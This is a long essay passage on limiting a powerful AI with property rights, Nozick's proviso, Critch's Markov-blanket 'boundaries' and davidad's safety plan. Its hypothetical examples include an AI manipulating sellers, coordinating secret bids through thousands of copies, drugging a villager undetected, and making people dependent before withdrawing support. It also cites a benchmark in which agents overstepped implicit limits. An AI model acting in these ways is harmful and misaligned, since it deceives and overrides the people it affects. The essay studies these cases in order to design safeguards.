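Delegation is fairly simple when a family hands over a farm, but an online account involves a third party, the owner of the system it runs on. *Delegation Rights* asks who should have the final say when a user authorises an AI agent to operate her account. It considers authority that she can revoke, that leaves the account in her name, and that never lets the agent do more than she could.

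If the platform decides, it can protect its security and other users' privacy. But it can also wait until the user and the agent's maker have spent money adapting to its system, then demand a share of the benefit or shut the agent out. Both can foresee this, so they invest too little. If the user decides, the two of them invest more, but some of the harm from leaked data or overloaded servers falls on other people, so the agent's maker spends too little on safety.

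The paper proposes certification as a compromise. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it was a machine, but it could refuse one that failed standards for authorisation, auditing, security and data use. The paper's simulations support this arrangement, but they only illustrate the model with assumed values and don't estimate what would happen on any real platform. The model also allows for platform control where the risks to third parties are large.

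A villager who gives the AI her bank login can decide what it may do with her money, but she can't authorize it to bypass the bank's security checks. A drafter could require the AI both to have her permission and to respect the rules of the system she uses. Otherwise, one careless villager could give the AI access to everyone else's records.

### Ownership as a reward

Economists have a reason for giving an agent ownership that doesn't depend on the agent's rights. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the fact that no contract covers every situation, so someone must have authority to decide in the situations it leaves out. A standard result is that joint profit is highest when an asset belongs to whoever makes the more important of the decisions the contract can't specify.

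To see why, suppose that a farm manager puts in effort $e$, which costs him $c(e)$ and produces a profit of $\pi(e)$. If he receives a fraction $s$ of the profit, he maximises

$$s\,\pi(e) - c(e),$$

and with $s$ below 1 he does too little, because part of the benefit goes to somebody else. If he buys the farm for a fixed price $F$, he maximises

$$\pi(e) - c(e) - F.$$

The price doesn't depend on his effort, so he now chooses the effort that creates the most value overall. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent. It works fully only if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind risk.

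Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that allocating property is a way of determining a reward function, since an owner's reward is whatever the asset earns. For an AI, "property rights" could simply mean a reward based on the results of the whole activity. For example, the designers of a system that tags photographs on a social network could reward it for accurate tags alone, or also for the network's size and advertising revenue and for avoiding bad publicity. The broader reward would have penalized Google's system for the bad publicity it caused by tagging black people as gorillas.

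Owning a farm gives a human manager an incentive to look after its soil. Developers can give an AI that incentive by training it on the farm's long-run results while the family keeps the land, so a drafter who wants the AI to look after the soil needn't make it the owner. An owner's incentive is also incomplete, because farm profit leaves out effects on the wells downstream. A benevolent AI with the score $U(w)$ already cares about those wells, so owning the farm would change what it could do about them but probably not what it wanted.

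Keeping the deed in human hands may protect the family less than it appears to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A family that can't follow the AI's accounts has only formal authority. Closer supervision also has a drawback. In the same economic model, an agent gathers less information when it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it.

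### How Locke and Nozick justify ownership

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke began with a world that belonged to everyone in common. Each person owns his body and labour, so when he gathers acorns or tills a field that nobody owns, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his. He must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and he may take only what he can use before it spoils.

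Locke thought people could easily meet these conditions because no man's labour could "subdue, or appropriate all", and no man could consume more than a small part. An AI running a million machines could till every unclaimed acre and start on the sea floor before its neighbours had begun work. Spoilage wouldn't restrain it either. Locke saw that people can avoid spoilage by exchanging goods for gold, which doesn't rot, and he held that people who use money have tacitly agreed to unequal holdings.

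Locke's account could even be used against the villagers. He said that if a man let the crops inside his fence rot, others could treat the land as waste and take it. He also estimated that enclosed land produced at least ten times as much as land left in common, and his example of vacant land was America, where people already lived. An AI that got a hundred times the villagers' yield might see their fields as waste too. A drafter who borrows Locke's rule should therefore apply it only to things that nobody owns or uses, and leave out any test of who would use them better.

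The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, kept Locke's condition but put less weight on labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a holding is just, whatever the overall distribution, if it has the right history: a just first acquisition, followed by just transfers or by the correction of an earlier injustice. In his best-known example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with \$250,000. If the money was fairly distributed beforehand and everyone paid willingly, Nozick couldn't see how the result could be unjust.

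Under Nozick's version of the proviso, nobody can come to own a thing if this leaves people who can no longer use it worse off, unless the owner compensates them. The proviso also applies to purchases, so a person who may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world may not buy it all either. If every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes.

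Nozick thought the proviso would almost never come into effect, because as one buyer acquires more of a resource, the rest becomes more expensive. He imagined two exceptions. A natural disaster might destroy everyone's supply except one owner's. Or a buyer might make simultaneous secret bids to separate owners, each of whom sells in the belief that the others still have plenty. Such bids would be very hard for a human buyer to organise, but an AI might arrange them within hours by having thousands of copies bid under different company names.

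The proviso also does little to limit the most likely way for a very able trader to get rich. It doesn't cover the losses of sellers who face a new competitor. It also doesn't cover a researcher who makes a drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms, because nobody had the drug before. An AI could therefore bankrupt every farm in the village by growing better wheat, and patent every new medicine, without breaching the proviso.

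How much protection is left depends on what we compare the villagers' position with. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) concludes that Nozick can't have meant a comparison with the status quo. He presumably meant something like a world without private property, which is a very low standard. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes this reading from a more demanding one, on which people must be no worse off than they would be without that particular piece of ownership.

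Suppose the AI buys the only ford across the river and closes it. This is acceptable under the undemanding reading, because the villagers still live far better than foragers would, but not under the demanding reading, because they have lost their crossing. A drafter should prefer the demanding reading, since the other permits almost anything short of catastrophe, but a reading can also be too demanding. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that the proviso, properly understood, implies that nobody owns any natural resources. If so, neither the AI nor the villagers could own their farms.

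Even the undemanding reading guarantees people a minimum of protection. Nozick said that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it. By the same reasoning, if the AI owned all the land and the villagers' labour had become worthless, it would have to let them stay and live. They would be safe from starvation but would depend on the AI for everything.

### Owning nine tenths without taking anything

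The following illustration uses invented growth rates. An AI starts with 1% of all wealth and increases it by 30% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year. After $t$ years, the AI's share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1.3^t}{0.01 \times 1.3^t + 0.99 \times 1.03^t}.$$

| Years | AI's wealth | Everyone else's wealth | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
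| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 29 | 2,015 | 233 | 90% |

The AI holds half of all wealth after about 20 years and nine tenths after about 29. It takes nothing from anybody, and everyone else ends up more than twice as rich as at the start. Under Nozick's theory, they have no grounds for complaint if every trade was just.

Growth of 30% a year for three decades is a strong assumption, because a large trader moves prices against itself and runs short of good investments. The AI would also have to create most of the 2,015 units it ends up owning, since the whole world held only 100 at the start. But a lower rate mainly delays the result. As long as the AI's wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's, its share approaches 100%.

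The villagers' extra wealth also buys less of whatever is in fixed supply. The AI could outbid them for every field that came up for sale, and for the local newspaper. It couldn't force anyone to sell, but fields come up for sale when their owners die, retire or fall into debt.

Wealth would become just as concentrated if the AI owned nothing. Under delegation, the family that employs the AI would hold nine tenths of the world's wealth, and under an A-corp, the A-corp's shareholders would. Arbel and colleagues reply to worries about AI oligarchy that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and may otherwise go to a few AI companies. This is a fair reply to people who object only to AI ownership. It also means that a drafter who wants to limit growth has to cover whoever benefits from the AI's work.

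### Selling the world for a dollar

The sales considered so far have all been fair. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant asked whether an AI built to respect property would simply use blackmail or deception to make us want to sell it the universe for a dollar.

Blackmail and deception are easier to exclude, at least on paper, because a sale under threat or false pretences lacks real consent. Purchases are harder to exclude when the AI has lawfully created the conditions for them. Suppose it sells wheat so cheaply that the village farms lose money for five years, then offers to buy them at the low price its wheat has caused. It has told no lies and threatened nobody, and the villagers are glad to find a buyer. A benevolent AI could do this with a clear conscience, because it expects to farm the land better and perhaps to pay the villagers a pension. A drafter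 could bar the AI from buying things whose price it has driven down, though someone would have to work out how much of the fall it caused.

Another participant, in a separate discussion, thought no such scheme was necessary, because mildly superhuman sales and advertising would be enough to shrink the human share of the universe over time. Each person might sell for reasons that seemed good at the time, much as people borrow from loan sharks.

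The opposing participant answered that super-persuasion is a special case of theft. If some humans learned to control minds, we would expect the law to deal with them, and it could deal with AIs the same way. People who care about the distant future could also buy shares of it from people who don't. His answer works at the extremes, but he conceded that the matter gets more confusing when an AI's methods are close to the ordinary persuasion we allow. For example, a villager might sell after one well-timed, truthful letter about her bad knee and the price of tractors. Nozick's theory gives little help here because he never specified what makes a transfer just, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

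### Caps, taxes and things the AI may not buy

The mildest remedy is a cooling-off rule, which lets a seller cancel within a set time. It protects sellers from pressure and hasty decisions. It does much less when the AI has given the seller good advice for ten years, because the seller will still trust it when the cancellation period ends. Advice from somebody the AI doesn't pay would help more, provided that person isn't relying on a copy of the same AI.

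A tax would slow the growth of the AI's wealth. Arbel and colleagues say that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that taxes might distort an AI's behaviour less than a human's because an AI may have no clear sense of leisure. Suppose the state in the growth example takes half of the AI's gains every year and pays them to everyone else. If people spend the money, the AI still reaches half of all wealth, but after about 42 years instead of 20. If they save all of it, and it grows at their usual 3%, the AI's share levels off at about 44%. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether people spend or save the money, and an AI that is good at selling things could persuade them to spend more.

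Nozick objected to taxes on earnings like Chamberlain's because he thought that taking the results of someone's labour amounts to part-owning him. The philosopher John Rawls answered that people earn their money on the known condition that some of it will be taxed, so the tax takes nothing they were entitled to keep. Rawls's reply seems stronger for an AI, because its makers can settle the terms before it earns anything. Settling them early is important, since an AI with half the world's wealth, or the AI's owners, could lobby to change them.

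A cap would stop the growth outright. If the cap were 10%, the AI in the example would reach it after about ten years and then have to give away anything it earned above that. This should bother a benevolent AI less than a greedy one, since a benevolent AI could keep building hospitals and give them away.

A cap on each AI's share depends on being able to count AIs. Ten AIs with 9% each could all be under the cap, but if they shared one goal, they would in effect be a single holder of 90%. Arbel and colleagues show how hard it is to count AIs that can copy, merge and split. A collective cap avoids this problem. *Toward Web 4.0* describes one for organisations that run on blockchains, where AIs' combined voting power may not exceed a fixed fraction of the total. Arbel and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, a licence that ties an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness.

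Finally, some things could be inalienable, meaning that their owners couldn't sell them. If each villager had a home and a field that she could rent out for a few years but never sell, no salesman could persuade her to give them up permanently. One participant in the online discussions similarly advised renting land to the AI instead of selling it. But a ban on sales would also stop a villager from using the proceeds to move to the city, or from borrowing against her house, which is odd if the aim is to leave her decisions to her.

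A better version puts the restriction on the AI. The villager may sell to anyone except an AI or somebody buying on its behalf. She keeps most of her freedom, though she may get a lower price. The inspectors have to watch for front men. Combined with a collective cap, this seems more reliable than judging whether each sale was fair, because it still works when the AI is much more persuasive than the judge.

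### Holdings with an unjust past

All these rules start from existing ownership, much of which began in theft. Suppose that in 1950 a landowner used forged deeds to take a village family's land. One third of that land is now part of the AI's farm, and the rest belongs to a neighbouring estate. An AI with full title can return its third to the family, while an AI with delegated authority needs its principal's consent. Neither may take the rest from the estate, even if it has found the forger's confession.

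Nozick's theory doesn't defend the estate. In his critique *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), the Marxist philosopher Cohen describes libertarians as holding that a just origin protects property against expropriation, however unequal the holdings become. A forged deed is not a just origin. Nozick accepted that past injustices should be corrected but had no detailed theory of how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is clear what to do about a goat stolen yesterday, while an injustice from 200 years ago raises the question of who owes what to whom. Nozick suggested that rough payments between whole classes of people might be the best available answer.

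A powerful AI could make the old injustices matter more by carrying today's holdings into a much richer future. In the comments on *on owning galaxies*, one participant expects that an AI that followed its company's specification could let the present economy grow into the next one, with money keeping its value and billionaires becoming trillionaires. Others doubted that the AI would follow the specification. If it did, the family cheated out of their field in 1950 might also miss out on a share of a galaxy.

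This is a serious objection to leaving titles as they are, but it doesn't follow that the AI should redistribute them. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, someone argued that a small team claiming to know the best set of property rights would enter a billion disputes at once and risk a violent response. The reply was that the AI would work out the answer from humanity's own preferences, and that people suffer and die while everyone waits. That reply depends on the AI getting the answer right when even the owners' great-grandchildren disagree about the facts.

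The limit can leave people to correct unjust ownership without making current ownership permanent. It should define property as whatever the law recognises at the time, so that if a court returns the estate's land to the family, the AI treats the family as the owners from that day. Before the ruling, the AI can publish the forged deeds, or pay for the family's lawyer if it has money of its own. It shouldn't use its wealth to block a land reform.

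Current law can't be the whole definition of property, though. In the American South in 1850, the law counted enslaved people as property, and an AI under this limit would have needed their owners' permission to help them escape. So a drafter has to specify that people are never property, even if the law counts them as such.

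## Deciding which effects on other people are forbidden

The AI could know which fields belong to the villagers and still not know what it is allowed to do to those fields from its own land. If it took a rule like "don't affect other people's property without their consent" literally, it could never do anything.

### Every act reaches somebody

Commenters put this objection to the reader who suggested that an AI should ask permission. If the AI speaks, somebody has to hear it. If it only thinks, it still uses electricity, which very slightly changes the power company's costs and eventually other people's bills. Chaos theory extends the objection further, since a tractor's exhaust today might change next month's weather. The commenter who gave the first two examples agreed that people find the difference between these effects and real harm obvious, but many obvious distinctions have turned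 out to be extremely hard to state precisely.

This objection defeats a rule against all effects, but it is much weaker against a rule that forbids only effects the AI can foresee. The tractor's exhaust is about as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the AI's forecast for the village is the same whether it drives or not. The electricity is a harder case, since the AI can foresee that a large data centre will raise prices. But nobody owns the price of electricity, whereas the villagers do own their houses and fields. Similarly, a new baker who draws customers from an old one takes nothing the old baker owned. So a drafter can ask first whether the AI could foresee the effect, and then whether it falls on someone else's property.

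Requiring people's permission can still leave them worse off because, as another commenter pointed out, people permit many things they don't want. Suppose the AI offers a villager \$300 a year to accept a lower water table, and explains the risks. She signs, and two summers later her well is dry. She consented, since she understood the offer and could have refused it. The drafter can let her withdraw, and can require the AI to ask again when the water starts to fall. Beyond that, the only way to prevent bad bargains is to let the AI overrule people for their own good, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

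The most worrying reply came from a third commenter, who argued that property rights are too loosely specified to prevent bad outcomes even in an economy that moves at human speed, and that a fast optimiser could settle on a result nobody likes before anyone can step in. Gaps in human law have been manageable because people find them slowly and courts fill them afterwards. Suppose the local water law restricts pumping from the river but doesn't cover wells dug beside it. A farmer might notice this after ten years and dig one well, while the AI might notice on its first day and dig forty. Salt water may have ruined the aquifer by the time a court rules.

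A default rule would help when no law covers an effect. If the effect would be large or hard to undo, the AI could wait until someone with authority has ruled on it. The village would lose some harmless inventions this way, or get them late.

### Three tests for a farm that takes water

Suppose the AI's farm takes a third of the river's summer flow, and sixty households live downstream. Three of them farm and lose part of their harvest. Most of the others notice nothing, but one man is delighted because his meadow has stopped flooding.

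The law of trespass covers physical entry onto land, and in common-law countries an owner can usually sue over it even if it did no damage. The AI's pump never enters anyone's land, so trespass doesn't apply. Nuisance covers substantial and unreasonable interference with the use of land, and the owners of the three farms might win a claim on that basis. Under water law, the same pump could be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. In much of the eastern United States, owners along a river may each make reasonable use of it, while in much of the western United States the earliest user has priority. This variation is a problem for anyone who wants a universal rule, though the villagers knew the local rule when they bought their land. A larger problem is that courts worked out what counts as "reasonable" by looking at human farmers, and that standard may not suit an AI.

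A threshold of harm would allow small effects and forbid larger ones, such as anything that costs a household more than 2% of its income. This protects the three farms and lets the AI ignore its smaller effects on the other fifty-seven households. But small harms add up. In a discussion of AI safety, one commenter imagined an AI that releases a little toxic gas, which does no harm until a billion such AIs make the planet uninhabitable. On the river, if fifty AI farms each took 2% of the water, each might stay under the threshold, but together they would take all the water. A threshold therefore has to cover the combined effect of all the AIs, and somebody has to divide the permitted harm among them.

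Actual consent would require the AI to ask everyone it affects. If each of the sixty households agreed with a probability of 95%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them agreed would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05.$$

The AI could offer money, but whoever signed last could demand most of the gain from the project. No human farmer needs unanimous approval to water a field. It seems better for the AI to ask only the people whom the law and the threshold require it to ask. If it has to ask only three farms, the chance of agreement rises to about 86%.

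All of these tests rely on courts, surveys or signatures. Some AI safety researchers have looked for a boundary between permitted and forbidden effects that an AI could identify from physical facts, without learning any law.

### Critch's definition of a boundary

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses the word "boundary" for whatever separates the inside of a living system from the outside. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border, but he doesn't mean just any social norm. According to Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An AI could then respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without having to work out its preferences.

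In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch divides the whole world at each time $t$ into four parts:

- $V_t$, the viscera, is the inside of the system. For a villager, this includes her organs and her thoughts.
- $A_t$, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as her speech and the movements of her hands.
- $P_t$, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mostly controls, such as the light reaching her eyes.
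- $E_t$, the environment, is everything else, including the AI.

All influence between the inside and the environment should pass through the boundary. Statisticians call a set of variables that does this a Markov blanket. Critch's full definition also requires the inside and the boundary together to make decisions that keep the system going, which excludes objects such as rocks.

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much influence gets in some other way. He calls this infiltration:

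$$\text{Infil}(\phi) = \underset{t \ge 0}{\text{Agg}}\; \text{Mut}_{\phi}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. $\text{Mut}$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing would improve a prediction of another. $\text{Agg}$ combines the results across time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Suppose you already know everything about the villager's inside and her boundary at this moment. Infiltration is how much better you could predict her next thoughts and actions if you also knew the state of the world around her. It is zero if the world affects her only through her senses.

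A matching formula covers leaks in the other direction:

$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) = \underset{t \ge 0}{\text{Agg}}\; \text{Mut}_{\phi}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin compares exfiltration to mind-reading. Others should learn what a person thinks from what that person says and does.

A hypothetical case shows what the first formula detects. A villager will sow either clover or barley and has no preference. Each time she has to choose, the AI tosses a fair coin to decide which crop to push her towards.

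| What the AI does | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Writes her a letter that persuades her every time | 0 bits |
| Secretly drugs her, so that her choice always matches the coin | 1 bit |
| Secretly drugs her, so that her choice matches the coin nine times in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Secretly drugs her into choosing clover every time, without tossing a coin | 0 bits |

In the second row, someone who knew all about her but not about the coin could only guess between two crops, which is one bit of uncertainty. The coin removes all of it. In the third row, some uncertainty remains:

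$$1 - \left(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\right) \approx 0.53$$

The letter scores zero because it enters through her eyes, and once you know what she has read, you learn nothing more from the coin. Zero is the right score for an honest letter, but a cunning and dishonest one would also score zero. A commenter on Lakin's post similarly complained that it doesn't help very much to know an attacker can only hijack you through the channels you already knew about.

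The last row is wrong. Mutual information compares histories, so it can't detect the drugging if the AI drugs her in every history. Another commenter had a related worry that the measure depends on the choice of distribution $\phi$, which is partly subjective. He suggested testing by intervention. Here, that means asking what she would have sown if someone had stopped the AI, which would reveal the drugging.

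A drafter would also want $\text{Agg}$ to be the maximum rather than the average. If the AI drugs her on one day in ten years, the average infiltration is about 0.0003 bits a day, while the maximum is still 1 bit.

Critch also allows welcome crossings, and his example is a fairly good physical picture of consent. Two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open up to each other to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's own decision-making continue, and that leads Bailey to open up, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

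In *Godseed* (2014), Eray Özkural had suggested a stricter condition: an AI could avoid interfering with another agent by seeking a "directional probabilistic independence" between itself and the agent's causal neighbourhood. Roughly, nothing the AI did would change the odds of anything happening near that agent. Critch's condition lets the AI send the villager a letter, but Özkural's seems to rule out the letter, a delivery of seed and a wave from the tractor. Özkural recognised this problem, writing that an AI with no other constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", and he wanted to add social instincts.

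The two ideas also lead to different answers about the river, and neither answer is good. Özkural's condition forbids the AI to take any water that would noticeably change the flow past the village. Critch's formula, applied to the villagers' bodies and minds, lets the AI take nearly all of the water, because the falling river and failing crops affect the villagers only through their senses.

### A safety rule that leaves out human values

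David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has the best-known plan for using boundaries in AI safety. When Lakin interviewed him for *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), his wider programme had about £50 million in UK government funding.

He wants to avoid having to teach a powerful AI everything that people value. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), davidad hopes that there is a set of features of the future which people can understand, and which would make human survival very likely if all of them stayed near zero. Violations of people's boundaries would be most of the list. The AI wouldn't need to know what makes a life good, only what counts as breaking into one. ("MVP" stands for minimum viable product, a software term for the simplest version that works.)

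Leaving out human values limits what the AI can protect people from. According to an April 2023 explanation of the plan, which Lakin quotes, such an AI could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. Attackers and epidemics come from outside a person's Markov blanket, but a tumour grows inside it, so treating the tumour would conflict with preserving the boundary.

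She might ask for treatment, but davidad concedes that his version of the idea handles this case badly, because an overzealous AI guarding her skin might stop the surgeon's knife. He thinks Critch's more ambitious idea of "boundary protocols", which would include consent, could solve this, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics. A property limit handles this case more easily, because her body belongs to her and she can allow the surgeon to operate.

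Even the pandemic is a less clear case than it seems. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) pointed out that viruses generally don't force their way through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and it is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without mentioning what is good for the cell.

In the same discussion, davidad judged seven test cases. His criterion uses a simplified causal model of a person, in which the world affects her only through the usual channels. An act violates her boundary if it makes the model's predictions less accurate than they would have been without the act.

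| Act | A violation, according to davidad? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Not sharing a cure with someone who is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are in it | Probably |
| Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade that you know someone will accept because of an advert they just saw | Definitely not |
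| Showing them the advert yourself | Maybe |

He calls the advert a weak point of the whole concept and wants additional rules against superhuman persuasion. One rule he suggests would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. In the village, that would also end the AI's advice about ploughing.

The second row applies to the river case. If destroying all of a person's food isn't a violation, then neither is drying out her field. This is why davidad wants to add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. These would keep the villagers alive, but they wouldn't protect the three farms as long as every household still had enough to eat and drink. Ordinary nuisance law gives the farms more protection than that.

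Under davidad's plan, the AI also has to do more than it would under a property limit. In 2022 he described a "night watchman", an AI whose only job is to guarantee its citizens a baseline of security. It is scored on whichever citizen fares worst, in violations suffered or in access to natural resources. Such an AI has to police everyone. A drafter can borrow davidad's idea of what counts as a violation and apply it only to the AI's own actions. The drafter would also have to choose how much a violation should weigh against other goods.

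### From metaphor to working method

A sceptic in the same comment thread argued that no reasonably precise definition of a boundary could be both useful and close to guaranteeing safety. It is easy to think of ways to destroy someone without crossing a narrow boundary. One wide enough to prevent that would overlap with everyone else's, and people would cross it so often that the rule would depend on what they had implicitly agreed to. Someone fairly objected that the sceptic was making a claim about all possible definitions without a step-by-step argument. But the examples support the sceptic's view. One commenter described a man who wants to hurt his acquaintance Steve and does it by creating and tormenting minds that Steve would care about, without ever telling him.

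The comments on the 2023 compilation include another example, which bears more directly on property. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. Everyone dies, even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The village could face a small version of this if the AI supplied cheap piped water from its own reservoir for twenty years, the wells silted up, and the AI then closed the valve. Lakin replied that the AI would be breaking a promise to support people, and that this is a kind of theft. That reply works only if the AI made such a promise. A drafter could require a long notice period before the AI withdraws anything people have come to depend on.

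Other readers have complained that people cite Critch's work as a settled concept when it is closer to a high-level metaphor. One of his defenders conceded that he mostly sets out a way of thinking and gives examples, with little argument for it. "Metaphor" is a little unfair to Part 3a, which has definitions and formulas. But to use the formulas, someone must first divide the entire world into four parts, and nobody knows how to do this for a real village. Critch also suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among many kinds of living systems, but he labels this as speculation.

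Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) raised a technical objection, pointing out that a fixed blanket can't follow something that moves in response to what it sees. If you mark out the patch of space where the villager is standing, she can walk out of it. A good reply was to use quantities that travel with her, such as the temperature of her skin wherever she is. Demski accepted that his argument had assumed too much, but he thought such blankets might lose their connection to cause and effect, which Critch needs in order to tell perceptions from actions.

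Later work has mostly made the boundaries more flexible. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows the boundary to change over time and treats its location as something to infer from data. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns each point in space a degree of separation between 0 and 1, instead of treating a boundary as either present or absent. This is more realistic, but a drafter who wanted a sharp line would have to choose a threshold and defend it.

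In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke describes a program he wrote to look for agents in unlabelled data. He starts from the fact that all real boundaries must leak, because an agent that took in nothing could never learn, so the program tolerates a small amount of leakage. It groups variables that carry information about one another, tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails.

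The program found agents in simulated data, but some results were odd. When several solar panels in different places responded identically to the sun, it counted them as one agent. It also quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. This second result is a problem in the river example, because the AI's farm and the village share the river. If the program merged them into a single agent, it would treat the dried-out fields as an effect internal to that agent.

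Zarncke says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data, and that it works poorly when what goes on inside them can't be observed, as with people. There isn't much other recent work to compare it with. The index of posts on the subject kept by Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* lists more than thirty from 2023 and 2024 and only Zarncke's from 2025.

### Property lines that no sensor can find

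The main obstacle to using physical boundaries in place of property is that ownership can change without any physical change to the thing owned, and better algorithms wouldn't remove that obstacle. Suppose a villager sells her field to the AI at noon. The soil, fence and crop stay the same, but the AI's tractor would have been trespassing before noon and isn't afterwards. Only the entry in the land register and people's beliefs about it have changed. Some property, such as a bank balance, a patent or a right to a tenth of the river's flow, has no physical boundary at all.

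Evan Miyazono, who helped to organise a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, said much the same in a comment on the interview with davidad. He thought boundaries could be used to formalise property rights, but that culture, law and custom determine where the boundaries are, so they vary widely from place to place. He saw an advantage in this, because developers could build AI systems to match the boundaries that local law already protects. He thought people could disagree even about the boundaries of the body. Breathing out near someone exposes them to a little carbon dioxide, and a host may serve a guest a little alcohol. He found it hard to think of one rule for how much is too much.

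A physical test can supplement the law in protecting bodies and minds, because the law was written for human offenders and a sufficiently capable AI might find a way to influence people that no statute mentions. Secretly drugging the villager is already illegal in every jurisdiction, but a measure like infiltration, corrected for interventions, would also detect methods that nobody has thought of yet. For fields, wells and savings, the AI has to learn the conventions that govern them.

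Current AI agents are not very good at that. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave agents harmless-looking requests that could have risky consequences. Some of the limits they ought to respect were explicit, some were implicit and had to be inferred from the files around them, and some were social. Most failures with implicit limits happened because the agents didn't recognise that there was a limit, although they had found everything they needed to infer it. They might take protected work for old clutter, for example. They often ignored social limits and did what the user had asked. Such an agent could read the whole land register and still miss that the village has always left the last of the summer water for the farm at the bottom of the valley.

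## Deciding how strict the limit is

An AI that knew every boundary and custom in the valley would still need to know how much weight to give each one. It could count crossing a boundary as a harm and cross whenever the benefit was large enough, but that policy would allow it to rob people for a good cause. If it refused to cross at all, it might have to let the village drown.

### Weighing harm more heavily than help

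Tim Freeman proposed a weighted limit in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, gives the AI two numbers for each person. When the AI helps someone, it multiplies the benefit by that person's compassion coefficient. When it harms someone, it multiplies the harm by that person's respect coefficient and subtracts the result. If everybody has the same coefficients and compassion is set at 1, an action $a$ scores

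$$S(a) = \sum_i b_i(a) - r \sum_i h_i(a)$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit to person $i$, $h_i$ is the harm to person $i$, and $r$ is the respect ratio.

At a ratio of 1, Freeman expected "Robin Hood" behaviour, in which the AI would take money or internal organs from one person to give to somebody who needed them slightly more. At a very high ratio, it would do almost nothing, because nearly every action harms somebody a little. Freeman's own breathing, for example, used oxygen that other people could have had. He thought that an AI with a similar metabolism, and with respect but no compassion, would probably kill itself to avoid doing such harm.

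Stopping a mugging harms the mugger, so the AI steps in only if the victim's gain is more than $r$ times the mugger's loss. Freeman wanted $r$ to be high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off for the AI's existence, but low enough that the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. He guessed that $r$ should be around 10. To improve on the guess, he suggested showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of the victims' losses and the attackers' gains. Peter McCluskey called this kind of approach fiddling with parameters to fit our intuitions, and a ratio that suits muggings may indeed be wrong for cases involving rivers.

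The sum also requires everyone's gains and losses to be in the same units. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, has the AI estimate each person's utility as a whole number on one bounded scale, such as 0 to 1023. He pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, and would agree that one person's wish to be alive tomorrow outweighs another's wish for dinner. Nobody can get more by wanting things more intensely, because nobody can go above 1023. But this method relies on the assumption that 1023 means as much for a placid villager as for a passionate one.

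### A theft and a rescue

Suppose the AI could take 1 unit of money from one villager and use it to give another villager 3. At a ratio of 1, this scores +2 (3 − 1), so the AI does it. At a ratio of 10, it scores −7 (3 − 10), so the AI doesn't.

Suppose that a woman is trapped in a lift, and the AI can save her only by diverting power, which makes the lights flicker in a million homes. The rescue is worth 100 units to her and harms each of the million people by 0.00002 units, or 20 in total. At a ratio of 1, the rescue scores 100 − 20 = +80. At a ratio of 10, it scores 100 − 200 = −100, so the AI doesn't divert the power and she dies.

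A ratio of 4 would stop this theft and allow this rescue. But the AI acts whenever the total benefit is more than $r$ times the total harm, and it's easy to find a terrible act with a higher ratio of benefit to harm than the rescue. For example, if each life is worth 100, killing one healthy villager and using the organs to save six others has a benefit of 600 and a harm of 100.

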